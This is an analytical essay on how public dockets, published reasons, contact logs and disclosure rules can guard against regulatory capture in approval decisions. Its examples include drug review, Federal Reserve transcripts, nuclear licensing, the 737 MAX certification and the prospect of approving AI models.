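# Public dockets, published reasons and disclosure as safeguards against regulatory capture in approval decisions

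## Regulatory capture and the records an approval leaves behind

Regulatory capture occurs when firms steer their regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards their own interests. Writing on the subject mostly concerns general rules, such as an emissions limit for a whole industry. But a regulator can also favour a firm in an approval decision, which settles whether one named product or activity may go ahead, such as a drug, an aircraft, a reactor or possibly an AI model. One common safeguard is a law requiring the regulator to publish the documents it received, the names of the people it met and the reasons for its decision, so that outsiders can check whether the firm got something it should not have.

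### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated the phrase with it ever since. On Stigler's account, the state has a power to coerce that no private citizen has, and an industry obtains the use of that power in exchange for votes and resources. Control over the entry of new rivals is among the most valuable benefits it can obtain. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let a new trunk airline start since Congress created the board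 in 1938.

Stigler argued that voters put up with this because a policy that enriches a compact industry may cost each of them only a few dollars, too little to make it worth discovering the loss, let alone organising against it. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson, from whom Stigler took the point that small groups act together more easily than large ones. Stigler added that anything that makes information easier for citizens to get weakens the effect, which is about as close as the article comes to a case for disclosure.

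Stigler's thesis went further than his evidence. One test used the dates when US states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations to check his prediction that larger and more urban occupations would win licences sooner. He reported that the results were not robust and that over half the coefficients were statistically insignificant. A later critic in ProMarket singled out the words "as a rule" as the clearest overclaim in Stigler's article.

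The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a harder test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process or result by which regulation, in law or in application, consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

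- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or profited from the regulator's decisions, does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected it. Carpenter and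 Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common at present.

"The public interest" is the vaguest term in the definition. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one workable measure is the statute the legislature enacted, as far as the courts have upheld it. This suits approvals fairly well, since a licensing statute usually sets a standard the product must meet.

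Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong by comparing regulation with having none at all. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still comes out ahead. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency. In the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer, though nobody has a count. If they are right, reducing industry influence in systems worth keeping is a modest but realistic goal for disclosure.

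Capture can also make a regulator either too lenient or too strict when it decides on approvals. Stigler worried about regulators who shut out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get a regulator to weaken or stop applying requirements that cost them money. A captured licensing body might approve a favoured firm's product without proper scrutiny, or it might delay a rival's application for years. To detect both, outsiders need to see refusals and delays as well as approvals.

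### Why approval decisions are vulnerable

A firm applying for approval has a great deal at stake and knows more than the official who decides. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled this as a game. The firm starts with a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator has. At each step it can run another test, submit the product or withdraw it, and the regulator accepts or rejects what is submitted. The regulator wants a higher standard than the firm does. In equilibrium the regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those that fall just short. This happens even though every test result is public in the model, because the firm's estimate from before testing stays private.

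The applicant also produces most of the evidence. A drug company assembles the dossier on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its decision, as Carpenter explained in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, start from the same difficulty for new technologies, including AI, where the experts who best understand the likely harms often work for the firms that hope to profit. The gap may be unusually wide for AI, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats as a prime example of three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources.

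The public, on the other side, is large, scattered and mostly unaware that a decision is pending. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes relative to the control group. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, suggested in an internal memorandum that the use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Carpenter and Ting use the case to illustrate the approval of a bad product. They do not allege capture, and a regulator can make a terrible mistake without favouring anyone.

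A regulator can also appear to do favours without being captured. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models a regulator that only learns from data and guards its reputation for safety, with no firm having any political pull. Firms that submit more products still get faster approvals because the regulator is less uncertain about them, even if a familiar firm has a below-average safety record. In the 1930s the radio company RCA told the Federal Communications Commission that FM broadcasting would interfere with AM radio and television, and the commission's restrictions then held FM back for over a decade. Callander and Li show that an honest regulator might do the same, even though it looks like capture, because an incumbent that already profits from the status quo shares more of the regulator's caution than a newcomer that gains only from approval.

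A tally of who wins approvals, and how fast, cannot establish capture. Evidence of the industry's action and intent is nearly always missing, and it has to come from records of how particular decisions were made: what the firm submitted, whom it met, and what the regulator's staff thought before and after the meeting.

### Approvals and rules

Much of what scholars know about these records comes from rulemaking, and approvals work differently. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main US statute on how federal agencies act, defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", and an order as a final decision in any other matter, including licensing. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* text defines a licence to include any "permit, certificate, approval, registration" or similar permission. Lawyers call the process of making an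 order "adjudication", even when there is no dispute.

For most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, take written comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, a process called notice-and-comment. Most approvals have no such common procedure. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), a primer for the US Congress, explains that the Administrative Procedure Act's trial-type hearings, with witnesses, cross-examination and written findings, apply to only a minority of adjudications. The rest are "informal", and their procedures come from the particular statute or, more often, from the agency's own rules and guidance. A few of the Act's provisions apply to all informal adjudications by default. The final decision is presumed to be open to court review, and an agency that denies a request must tell the applicant why.

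That last duty covers denials, so a firm can find out why its application was rejected, but by default the public has no matching right to an explanation when an application is approved. For anyone worried about capture, the reasons for approvals usually matter more than the reasons for denials.

The difference between rules and approvals also limits how far the evidence applies to approvals. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets on AI, covering proposed regulations and requests for information. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed a complete set of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air emissions. The well-known finding that business dominates many comment processes is also about rules. The imbalance is presumably worse in approvals, where a single firm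 cares intensely and few others know the application exists, but these studies did not measure it.

### One application, from filing to decision

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a system in which a company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe before the regulator lets the company sell it. The stages vary by industry. US aviation officials certify an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. Nuclear regulators issue a construction permit and an operating licence. A drug goes through laboratory research, clinical trials, agency review and monitoring after sale.

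Long before applying for approval, a company runs trials and may meet with the regulator to ask which trials it will accept. The regulator could publish the dates of these meetings, who attended and the agreed test plan. Few outsiders are watching at this stage, although it shapes the terms of the later decision. The company may also give up at this point, as firms do in Carpenter and Ting's model when they expect a rejection. The regulator then has no decision to explain, even if an official's discouragement caused the company to give up.

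Next the company files its dossier and marks some pages as confidential. This confidentiality claim asserts that the regulator must not publish those pages. The regulator could announce the application, list every document in it and release whatever the claim does not cover.

During a review, which may take months, staff check the data, send the company questions and may consult outside scientists. Patients or competitors may write in, and the company's chief executive may telephone the head of the agency. Each of these leaves, or could leave, a record to publish: the questions and answers, the staff's written assessments, the letters, a note that the call took place. If the agency publishes these records before it decides, outsiders can still send in corrections, whereas afterwards they can only criticise or sue.

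The regulator then approves the drug, refuses it or approves it with conditions. It could publish the conditions, its reasons and any disagreement among its staff. Monitoring follows, and litigation may follow too. In litigation, a court reviews the decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. The FDA published Graham's memorandum on Vioxx at this late stage, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

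### Four tools and a fallback

The docket is the indexed file of documents for one decision, open to the public in whole or in part. Most federal agencies post their rulemaking dockets on a shared website, regulations.gov. A docket overlaps with the administrative record, but a court may see pages that are not in the public part of the docket.

A statement of reasons is the agency's published explanation of what it decided, on what evidence and why. The docket holds everyone's material, and the statement commits the agency to saying which of that material mattered to the decision.

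A contact log is an agency's published list of its meetings and calls with outsiders about a decision. It is aimed mainly at ex parte contacts, which are communications with a decision-maker about a pending matter, made outside the public record and without including the other parties. The Administrative Procedure Act excludes requests for status reports from its definition of such communications, so the definition does not cover a firm's request for only an update on its application.

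A lobbying register is a public database in which lobbyists or their clients report whom they lobby, on what issues and at what cost. Officials fill in the meeting log, so a reader with access to both records can look for meetings that appear in only one.

When US agencies do not publish a record, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), subject to listed exemptions. Unlike the other tools, which release information without a request, FOIA requires someone to ask and to have some idea of what to ask for. Tran and colleagues, for example, filed FOIA requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public.

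### Who would use the records

A published record is a deterrent only if someone is likely to read it. Courts read the record and the reasons only after a party sues, and Wagner and colleagues note that material outsiders place in the public record can later support such a challenge. Legislators can compare a decision with the statute they passed. Rival firms have the expertise to find a flaw in an applicant's data and the money to pursue it, but they have their own reasons for wanting a refusal, as RCA did. Journalists get more from logs, registers and FOIA requests than from a technical dossier. Public-interest groups come closest to representing the diffuse public in Stigler's account, but they are the first to run short of staff. Wagner and colleagues warn that a proceeding can become so large and technical that it effectively shuts out less wealthy groups.

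### When the product is an AI model

Mark and Scher consider approval of an AI model at three points: before training, before release of the weights, and before the developer offers access over the internet. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so a regulator that put them in a public docket would release the model while still reviewing it. A hazardous capability finding is a test result showing that a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It may be the most important evidence in the file, but publishing it in detail could help someone cause that harm.

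Both problems make confidentiality claims harder to assess, but neither prevents a regulator from saying what it decided and why, although the US reviews of frontier models in 2026 published no reasons. A drug company that asks for secrecy is mostly protecting its profits, while an AI developer may be protecting its profits, the public or both. The regulator has to work out which before deciding what goes in the docket.

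## How disclosure could deter favouritism, and how it could make it worse

Disclosure rules are meant to deter officials from doing firms favours. If outsiders can see the record, they may notice a favour and punish the official for it. Economists and political scientists have developed this theory and have also found several ways publicity can backfire.

### Slack and fire alarms

Levine and Forrence (1990), in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, explained capture through "slack", the room an official has to adopt policies that well-informed voters would reject. Slack exists because watching officials takes time and money. An official can use it to help a firm, avoid work or pursue a personal idea of the public interest. Slack shrinks when an issue reaches the public agenda, for example through a scandal, because voters then learn about the decision with almost no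 effort or expense.

Newspapers never cover most approval decisions. They did cover the Vioxx approval, but only after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Disclosure is meant to reduce slack in the ordinary cases by making it easier for the few people who care about a decision to find out what happened.

Legislators have the same difficulty in watching their agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted "police patrols", in which Congress inspects agencies itself, with "fire alarms", in which it relies on others to complain. Bawn explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that a Congress that seems to do little monitoring may still have control, because the prospect of complaints deters some misbehaviour.

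McCubbins later argued with Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that administrative procedures work as fire alarms too. An agency that must follow notice-and-comment procedures cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy, because affected groups have had time to object. Congress also influences who can raise the alarm. Bawn notes that it can strengthen the interests it wants to help by giving particular groups easier access to the agency.

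The people who raise concerns about a decision are usually those it affects, so a bad approval can go unchallenged. A firm whose application fails will complain immediately, and a rival may complain when an application succeeds. But if a bad product has no close rival and its risks are spread thinly over many users, perhaps nobody will have enough at stake to read the file.

### An illustrative model

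A simple model, purely illustrative, puts these ideas together. Suppose an official cares only about personal gain and loss. Favouring a firm pays when

b > r × d × c

where b is the official's gain from the favour, r is the chance that an outsider reads the record, d is the chance that the record reveals the favour to someone who reads it, and c is the cost to the official of exposure. The right-hand side is the expected cost of the favour. In the table, b is 10 and c is 100.

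| Situation | r | d | Expected cost | Does the favour pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few outsiders look at the docket | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | Yes |
| An outsider is twice as likely to read it | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | No |
| The regulator then redacts some of the revealing pages | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | Yes |

Because the three factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them can offset high values for the others. A huge docket deters nobody if it lacks the one page that reveals the favour. Exposing favours also does little good if no court, legislator or employer will punish them. If c were 50 in the second row, for example, the expected cost would fall back to 6.

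The model treats r and d as independent, although people probably stop reading dockets in which they have never found anything useful, so heavy redaction could lower both. It also leaves out honest officials. Suppose a proper approval looks like a favour to one reader in twenty. With r at 0.4 and c at 100, an official who gains nothing by approving a good product faces an expected cost of 2, so refusing it might look safer.

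### What the firm can offer

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; article version 1991) modelled where the gain b comes from. They wrote that outright bribes are possible but uncommon. More often, the firm can offer a future job, a friendly relationship or help through elected officials whose campaigns it supports. It can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, which would not appear in any contact log or lobbying register.

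Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly whose costs may be low or high, and only the firm knows which. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out. It can then prove what it found or pretend that it found nothing, but cannot forge evidence. If Congress stays ignorant, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference as profit. The firm is therefore willing to pay the agency to keep quiet.

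Paying the agency is inefficient, however. Each dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar, partly because both sides risk legal sanctions. Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, as long as the reward is at least

(firm's profit from secrecy) ÷ (firm's cost per dollar delivered).

Suppose secrecy is worth $10 million to the firm, and the firm must spend $2 to deliver $1 of benefit to the agency. Its best offer is then worth $5 million to the agency. If registers and logs made favours riskier and raised the firm's cost to $4 per dollar of benefit, its best offer would be worth $2.5 million. Disclosure could therefore lower b in the simple model as well as raise r. It could also leave the agency with no secrecy to sell, since an agency can't hide a finding that is already in the docket.

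In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can also make the agency's report matter less to the firm by changing the firm's contract so that a low-cost firm earns less from being mistaken for a high-cost one. This makes collusion less tempting but weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that opposing interest groups will limit each other's influence. An interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because the agency can help it by hiding information. In one version, an ignorant Congress orders less output from a high-cost firm, which reduces pollution. Environmentalists, like the firm, then want the agency to hide some of its findings. When Congress cannot do without the firm's product, the firm's profits rise as environmentalists become more powerful.

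All of this concerns the price and output of a monopoly and carries over to approvals only by analogy. The closest equivalent in approvals is a reviewer who finds a flaw in the applicant's data and leaves it out of the report. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm knows what the agency has found. That assumption matters because the scope for capture depends on whether the interest group and the agency share information, as Lefebvre and Martimort show in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*. A regulator that shows draft findings only to the applicant may create the conditions for a deal.

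### When watching an expert makes the advice worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) uses a model to show that an employer can be harmed by seeing what an expert does if the expert wants to look able, although information about how the action turned out helps the employer. The harm is an exception to what economists often assume, which is that an employer can only gain from seeing more of what an employee does.

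His main example is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to drug review. In this version, half of all drugs are dangerous and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always recognises a dangerous drug but can only guess about a safe one, while a less able reviewer guesses about both. Nobody, including the reviewers themselves, knows which reviewers are able.

Suppose the public learns only whether the reviewer's recommendation turned out to be right. Reviewers then look most able when they are right, so they follow their own judgement and are right five times in eight. The public's estimate of the chance that a reviewer is able starts at 1/2, rises to 3/5 after a correct recommendation and falls to 1/3 after a wrong one.

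Now suppose the regulator also publishes the recommendation, and the public assumes that reviewers still follow their own judgement. If a drug proves dangerous, the public thinks a reviewer who warned against it has a 2/3 chance of being able, and one who cleared it has no chance, because an able reviewer never makes that mistake. If the drug proves safe, the chance stays at 1/2 whichever recommendation the reviewer made. A reviewer who warns never looks worse than one who clears the drug and sometimes looks much better, so even a reviewer who privately thinks a drug is safe will warn against it. Reviewers end up making the same recommendation about every drug, they are right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about who is able.

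The example is deliberately extreme. Publishing a reviewer's recommendation does no harm when both possible recommendations are about equally good evidence of ability. If able reviewers could recognise a safe drug at least three times in four, reviewers would follow their own judgement even when their recommendations were published, and publication would help the public tell which reviewers were able.

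Prat also found that conformity is harder to prevent when outsiders cannot see the consequences, because only the fear of failure discourages it. Approvals look vulnerable to this problem because the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and after a refusal nobody may ever learn whether the product was safe. A reviewer worried about reputation has reason to lean towards refusal, which would please an incumbent that wants to keep newcomers out, even one that never contacted anyone.

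This model does not show that publicity increases capture, because none of its experts takes favours. A legislature might reasonably accept some extra conformity in exchange for fewer favours. But staff may stop writing down the objections that would have revealed capture, which would make it harder to detect.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how officials respond to publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned that publication would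 reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The change surprised most members and was not a response to how the committee was deliberating, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to do so, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They built a dataset from the committee's deliberations and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew the public would read their words.

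Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as harm. They analysed the speech of the 19 members serving at the time of the change, over the four years before it and the four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the language into topics. They separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepared, from its discussion of policy, in which members reacted to Greenspan's proposal.

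Comparing the transcripts before and after publication does not isolate its effect. The economy also changed, and after 1993 staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared members by experience, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to make. The table's last column gives the extra change for a newer member relative to a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, as a share of the average before publication.

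| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newer members |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

Newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly, and they brought a wider range of topics to the economic discussion. But in the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower agenda. The researchers found no such pattern when they tested October 1990 as a false date for the change.

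The evidence on dissent itself is weaker. The researchers estimated, from the topics newer members discussed, that these members became about 3.5% more likely not to dissent. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the language into 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant effect using Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent.

To weigh the good effect against the bad, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics one member raised later appeared in what others said. By this measure, newer members gained influence. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. They did not claim that monetary policy improved, and greater influence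 would not show that it had, since colleagues can take up a topic even when the argument is weak.

No firm was applying to this committee, so the study cannot show whether publicity deters favours. It does suggest that officials prepare more and say less when they expect others to read their words, even if only five years later.

### Private talks and visible rewards

Officials who don't want their discussion published can settle the matter before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Hansen and colleagues quote, recalled that in the week before each meeting the chairman, Alan Greenspan, would visit the governors one by one to explain which way he was leaning. The researchers could not rule out that such talks affected the debate. The governors worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and had the most opportunity to talk to him privately. The main results became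 stronger when the researchers left them out, so these talks are unlikely to explain the findings.

Applicants and officials have reason to talk privately, so if a contact log covers meetings but not telephone calls, some of their conversation will presumably move to the telephone. The log will then make the decision look cleaner than it was, which could be worse than having no log if it leads outsiders to stop looking.

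Publicity can also help a firm check that officials it paid did what they promised. Secret ballots make it hard to buy votes because the buyer can't tell how anyone voted, but if votes are published, a lobbyist can see which panel members kept their promises. The published record adds little when one official approves or refuses a product, because the firm learns the outcome anyway. When a commission or an expert panel decides, the firm might not know how each member voted unless the votes are published.

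Making rewards visible can also encourage favouritism. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer to offer regulators lucrative future jobs instead of secret bribes. An official who accepts a secret promise has little assurance that the firm will keep it. When lenient regulators openly move to well-paid jobs in the industry, those still in office can see that the firm rewards leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz usually favour allowing such jobs depending on what the regulator reported, rather than banning them outright.

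### Conflicts of interest that advisers declare

Regulators often ask outside experts for advice and require them to declare any financial ties to the applicant. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such declarations can leave the person who receives the advice worse off. People do not discount a biased adviser's advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. The adviser may also exaggerate more after disclosing it, both because giving fair warning makes exaggeration feel justified and because the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms further.

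Some other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the effect. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain also co-wrote the original study, so he is defending his own result. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with reputations to protect advised clients on how much money was in jars of coins. Mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, and it may have been unnecessary where advisers had to compete for clients.

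These experiments are only weak evidence against dockets. A declaration gives the reader a reason to be suspicious but no way to work out how wrong the advice is, whereas a docket that contains the trial data lets a competent reader check the advice directly. The experiments do count against assuming that declaring a conflict solves it. An adviser who has already declared a conflict may feel that exposure would do them less harm, which means a lower c in the simple model.

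### When disclosure should help

The strongest case is for publishing contacts between officials and the applicant. Officials need some privacy to try out half-formed ideas on each other, but a firm asking for an approval has a much weaker claim to privacy. The firm might volunteer less if the public could read its letters, but a regulator that can refuse the product can usually insist on the information it needs. The published log also has to cover calls, messages and informal conversations, because otherwise it will mostly contain contacts that no one wanted to hide.

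Publishing staff opinions requires more care, and the Bank of England's interest-rate committee offers a possible model. Hansen and colleagues describe how its members debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements the next. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. A licensing agency could similarly keep early discussions private and publish each reviewer's finished assessment, including any dissent.

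The reasons to delay disclosure conflict with the reasons to disclose early. Prat's results favour withholding an expert's action until outsiders can see its consequences, and he notes that all of the more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is pending. But outsiders can correct a mistake only if they see the evidence before the decision. An agency can avoid most of the conflict by publishing the applicant's data early and its reviewers' opinions after the decision. It should then keep publishing what happens to approved products, since reviewers have less reason to conform when the public can see who was right.

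Publication also needs a capable reader and someone with the power to act on what the reader finds. A regulator can appoint such a reader. Suppose that in the simple model it must redact heavily, but appoints an independent reviewer who always reads the full file. If the firm has not also captured the reviewer, r is 1 and d returns to 0.3 for that reviewer, so the expected cost of the favour is 30, three times the official's gain.

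## The public docket: what it contains and what it lets outsiders do

How much a docket helps outsiders correct or challenge an approval depends on which documents officials put in it and when. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has published detailed recommendations for keeping dockets. They cover rulemaking rather than approvals, but an agency that approves products could manage its files in much the same way.

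### From the agency's file to the court's

The public docket and the administrative record, which the agency certifies to a court if someone sues, should both come from a fuller internal record. According to ACUS, that internal record should contain the agency's notices, everything outsiders submitted, transcripts or recordings of any oral presentations, reports from advisory committees, and anything else the agency considered. An agency has "considered" a document once an official with real responsibility for the matter has read it to judge its significance. The agency should not exclude a document just because that official disagreed with it or did not rely on it. This matters for capture because an official who wants to favour a firm has the most reason to leave out evidence against the firm's case.

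An agency should start the record no later than the day it publishes a proposal and include the material it used to prepare the proposal. It should name a custodian to collect the documents, and index the docket where feasible. The public version should include as much of the record as the law allows. Agencies may withhold trade secrets, classified information and internal deliberations. Some give the court a list of what they withheld. Others leave out privileged documents without identifying them, and outsiders can hardly contest the withholding of documents they don't know exist.

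The official list for approvals is shorter. When a federal appeals court directly reviews an agency order, *Rule 16 The Record on Review or Enforcement* defines the record as the order, any findings or report on which it is based, and the pleadings, evidence and other parts of the agency's proceedings.

### Overton Park and the missing document

The leading case on these records began when the US Secretary of Transportation approved an interstate highway through Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law barred funding for a road through a park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. Residents sued, and the government defended the decision with affidavits prepared after the lawsuit began. In 1971 the Supreme Court rejected the affidavits as after-the-fact justifications. It told the lower court to judge the decision on the full record before the Secretary at the time.

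Hurst explains in *The Scope of Evidentiary Review in Constitutional Challenges to Agency Action* that the record rule prevents an agency from defending a weak decision with new evidence. It also usually prevents a challenger from attacking the decision with evidence the agency never had. The Supreme Court applied the rule to an approval decision, the refusal of a bank charter, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973).

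The rule makes timing crucial for outsiders. If an engineer finds a flaw in an applicant's data and sends the analysis to the agency before the decision, it belongs in the record, and a court can ask whether the agency ignored it. If the engineer sends it a week after the decision, it will usually be useless in court.

An approval can stand even if a document is missing from the record. If the agency considered the document but left it out, a challenger can ask the court to "complete" the record. Courts presume that officials compiled the record honestly, so the challenger generally needs clear evidence that the agency considered the document. If the agency never considered it, the challenger must ask the court to "supplement" the record, which generally requires a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Hurst notes that lower courts rarely find such a showing. The federal appeals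 court in Washington, which hears many cases against agencies, also allows additions when an agency deliberately or negligently left out documents that may have counted against its decision.

One of the rare successes involved an approval decision. A group of Chippewa applied to the Department of the Interior to turn a greyhound track into a casino, and the department refused, citing opposition from nearby communities. The applicants found communications between rival tribes, legislators, lobbyists and the Secretary's staff. In 1997 a federal court in Wisconsin decided that these raised a "substantial suspicion" of improper behaviour and let the applicants add evidence to the record. But the applicants first had to show the court some evidence of influence, which most challengers would not have without a contact log.

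An official record can also look complete but mislead. National Law Review's *Going Beyond* describes the 2019 Supreme Court case over adding a citizenship question to the US census. The record showed that the Justice Department had asked for the question to help it enforce voting rights, but evidence from outside the record revealed that this was not the real reason.

### Nuclear licensing and the route around it

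The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, runs one of the more open approval systems. Its online document library, ADAMS, holds licence applications, the commission's questions, the applicants' answers and the staff's safety evaluations, apart from proprietary and security-sensitive material. The Atomic Energy Act lets anyone whose interests a licence may affect request a hearing. The commission has traditionally required that person to identify a specific dispute with the application, which would be very hard to do if the docket didn't make the application public.

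Some reactor approvals moved outside this system in 2025. That May, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for experimental reactors. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a 1974 law left the department in charge of nuclear research and demonstration and gave the NRC responsibility for commercial safety. In practice the department had regulated a handful of reactors on government land. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the pilot extended the department's authority to 11 designs from 10 private companies, including some reactors outside the national laboratories. The NRC lent about a dozen experts to the reviews and still licenses ordinary commercial reactors.

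For the pilot reactors, the public lost the NRC's docket and the right to request an NRC hearing. For a while, it also could not see the safety standards. The department's reviewers apply internal "orders", which the department can change without public comment but has historically posted online. Over the autumn and winter of 2025, officials cut more than 750 pages from over a dozen orders, about two-thirds of their length. They merged seven security directives totalling over 500 pages into one 23-page order. They shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public.

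The department told NPR that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" and planned to publish the orders later in 2026. The copies NPR obtained had "Approved" on their covers, and reviewers were already using them. The department posted the orders about a month after NPR revealed them and told NPR it had done so in reply to a FOIA request (NPR, 2026).

Other parts of the programme stayed public. The department had to publish its proposal to relax some worker safety standards because those standards are formal regulations. It also opened a docket on its plan to exempt advanced reactors from detailed environmental review. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, responded there with its *Comments regarding DOE categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors* (2026). But both proposals were about general policy, and neither gave outsiders the safety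 case for a named reactor.

The main argument for the new route is speed. The Department of Energy reported that four designs won preliminary safety approval in less than a year, and it expects the test data to help companies apply for NRC licences later. In a separate filing, NIRS (2026) argued that a proposed NRC rule would abandon the commission's duty to license commercial reactors. If the commission comes to rely on the department's findings, a licence with a public docket could be based on safety reviews that outsiders never saw.

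None of this proves capture. The companies had access that the public lacked, including a "Concierge Team" for each applicant that reported directly to the energy secretary, although the department said the team had no authority over safety reviewers. But the president ordered the programme, and nothing NPR published shows that the companies wrote the cuts. A docket containing their comments on the draft orders could have helped to establish whether they did.

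### What outsiders could see of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration publishes less about aircraft than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does about reactors. Anyone can read an aircraft's type certificate data sheet, which lists the safety standards that apply to the aircraft. The agency also publishes "special conditions", which are extra requirements for novel features that its existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer's evidence that the aircraft meets these standards mostly stays private.

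The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor reading. The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how the FAA had certified the flight controls.

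An outsider in 2017 could have read the data sheet, but it might have misled them. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the sheet implied a rule on cockpit equipment applied to the whole aircraft, when Boeing had applied it only in part. Special conditions would have alerted outsiders only to features the FAA had recognised as novel, and JATR found that the certification had not adequately considered new uses of particular design features. The safety analyses of MCAS were not public, and pilots could not learn about the software from their manuals because references to it were removed from the draft operating manual during certification.

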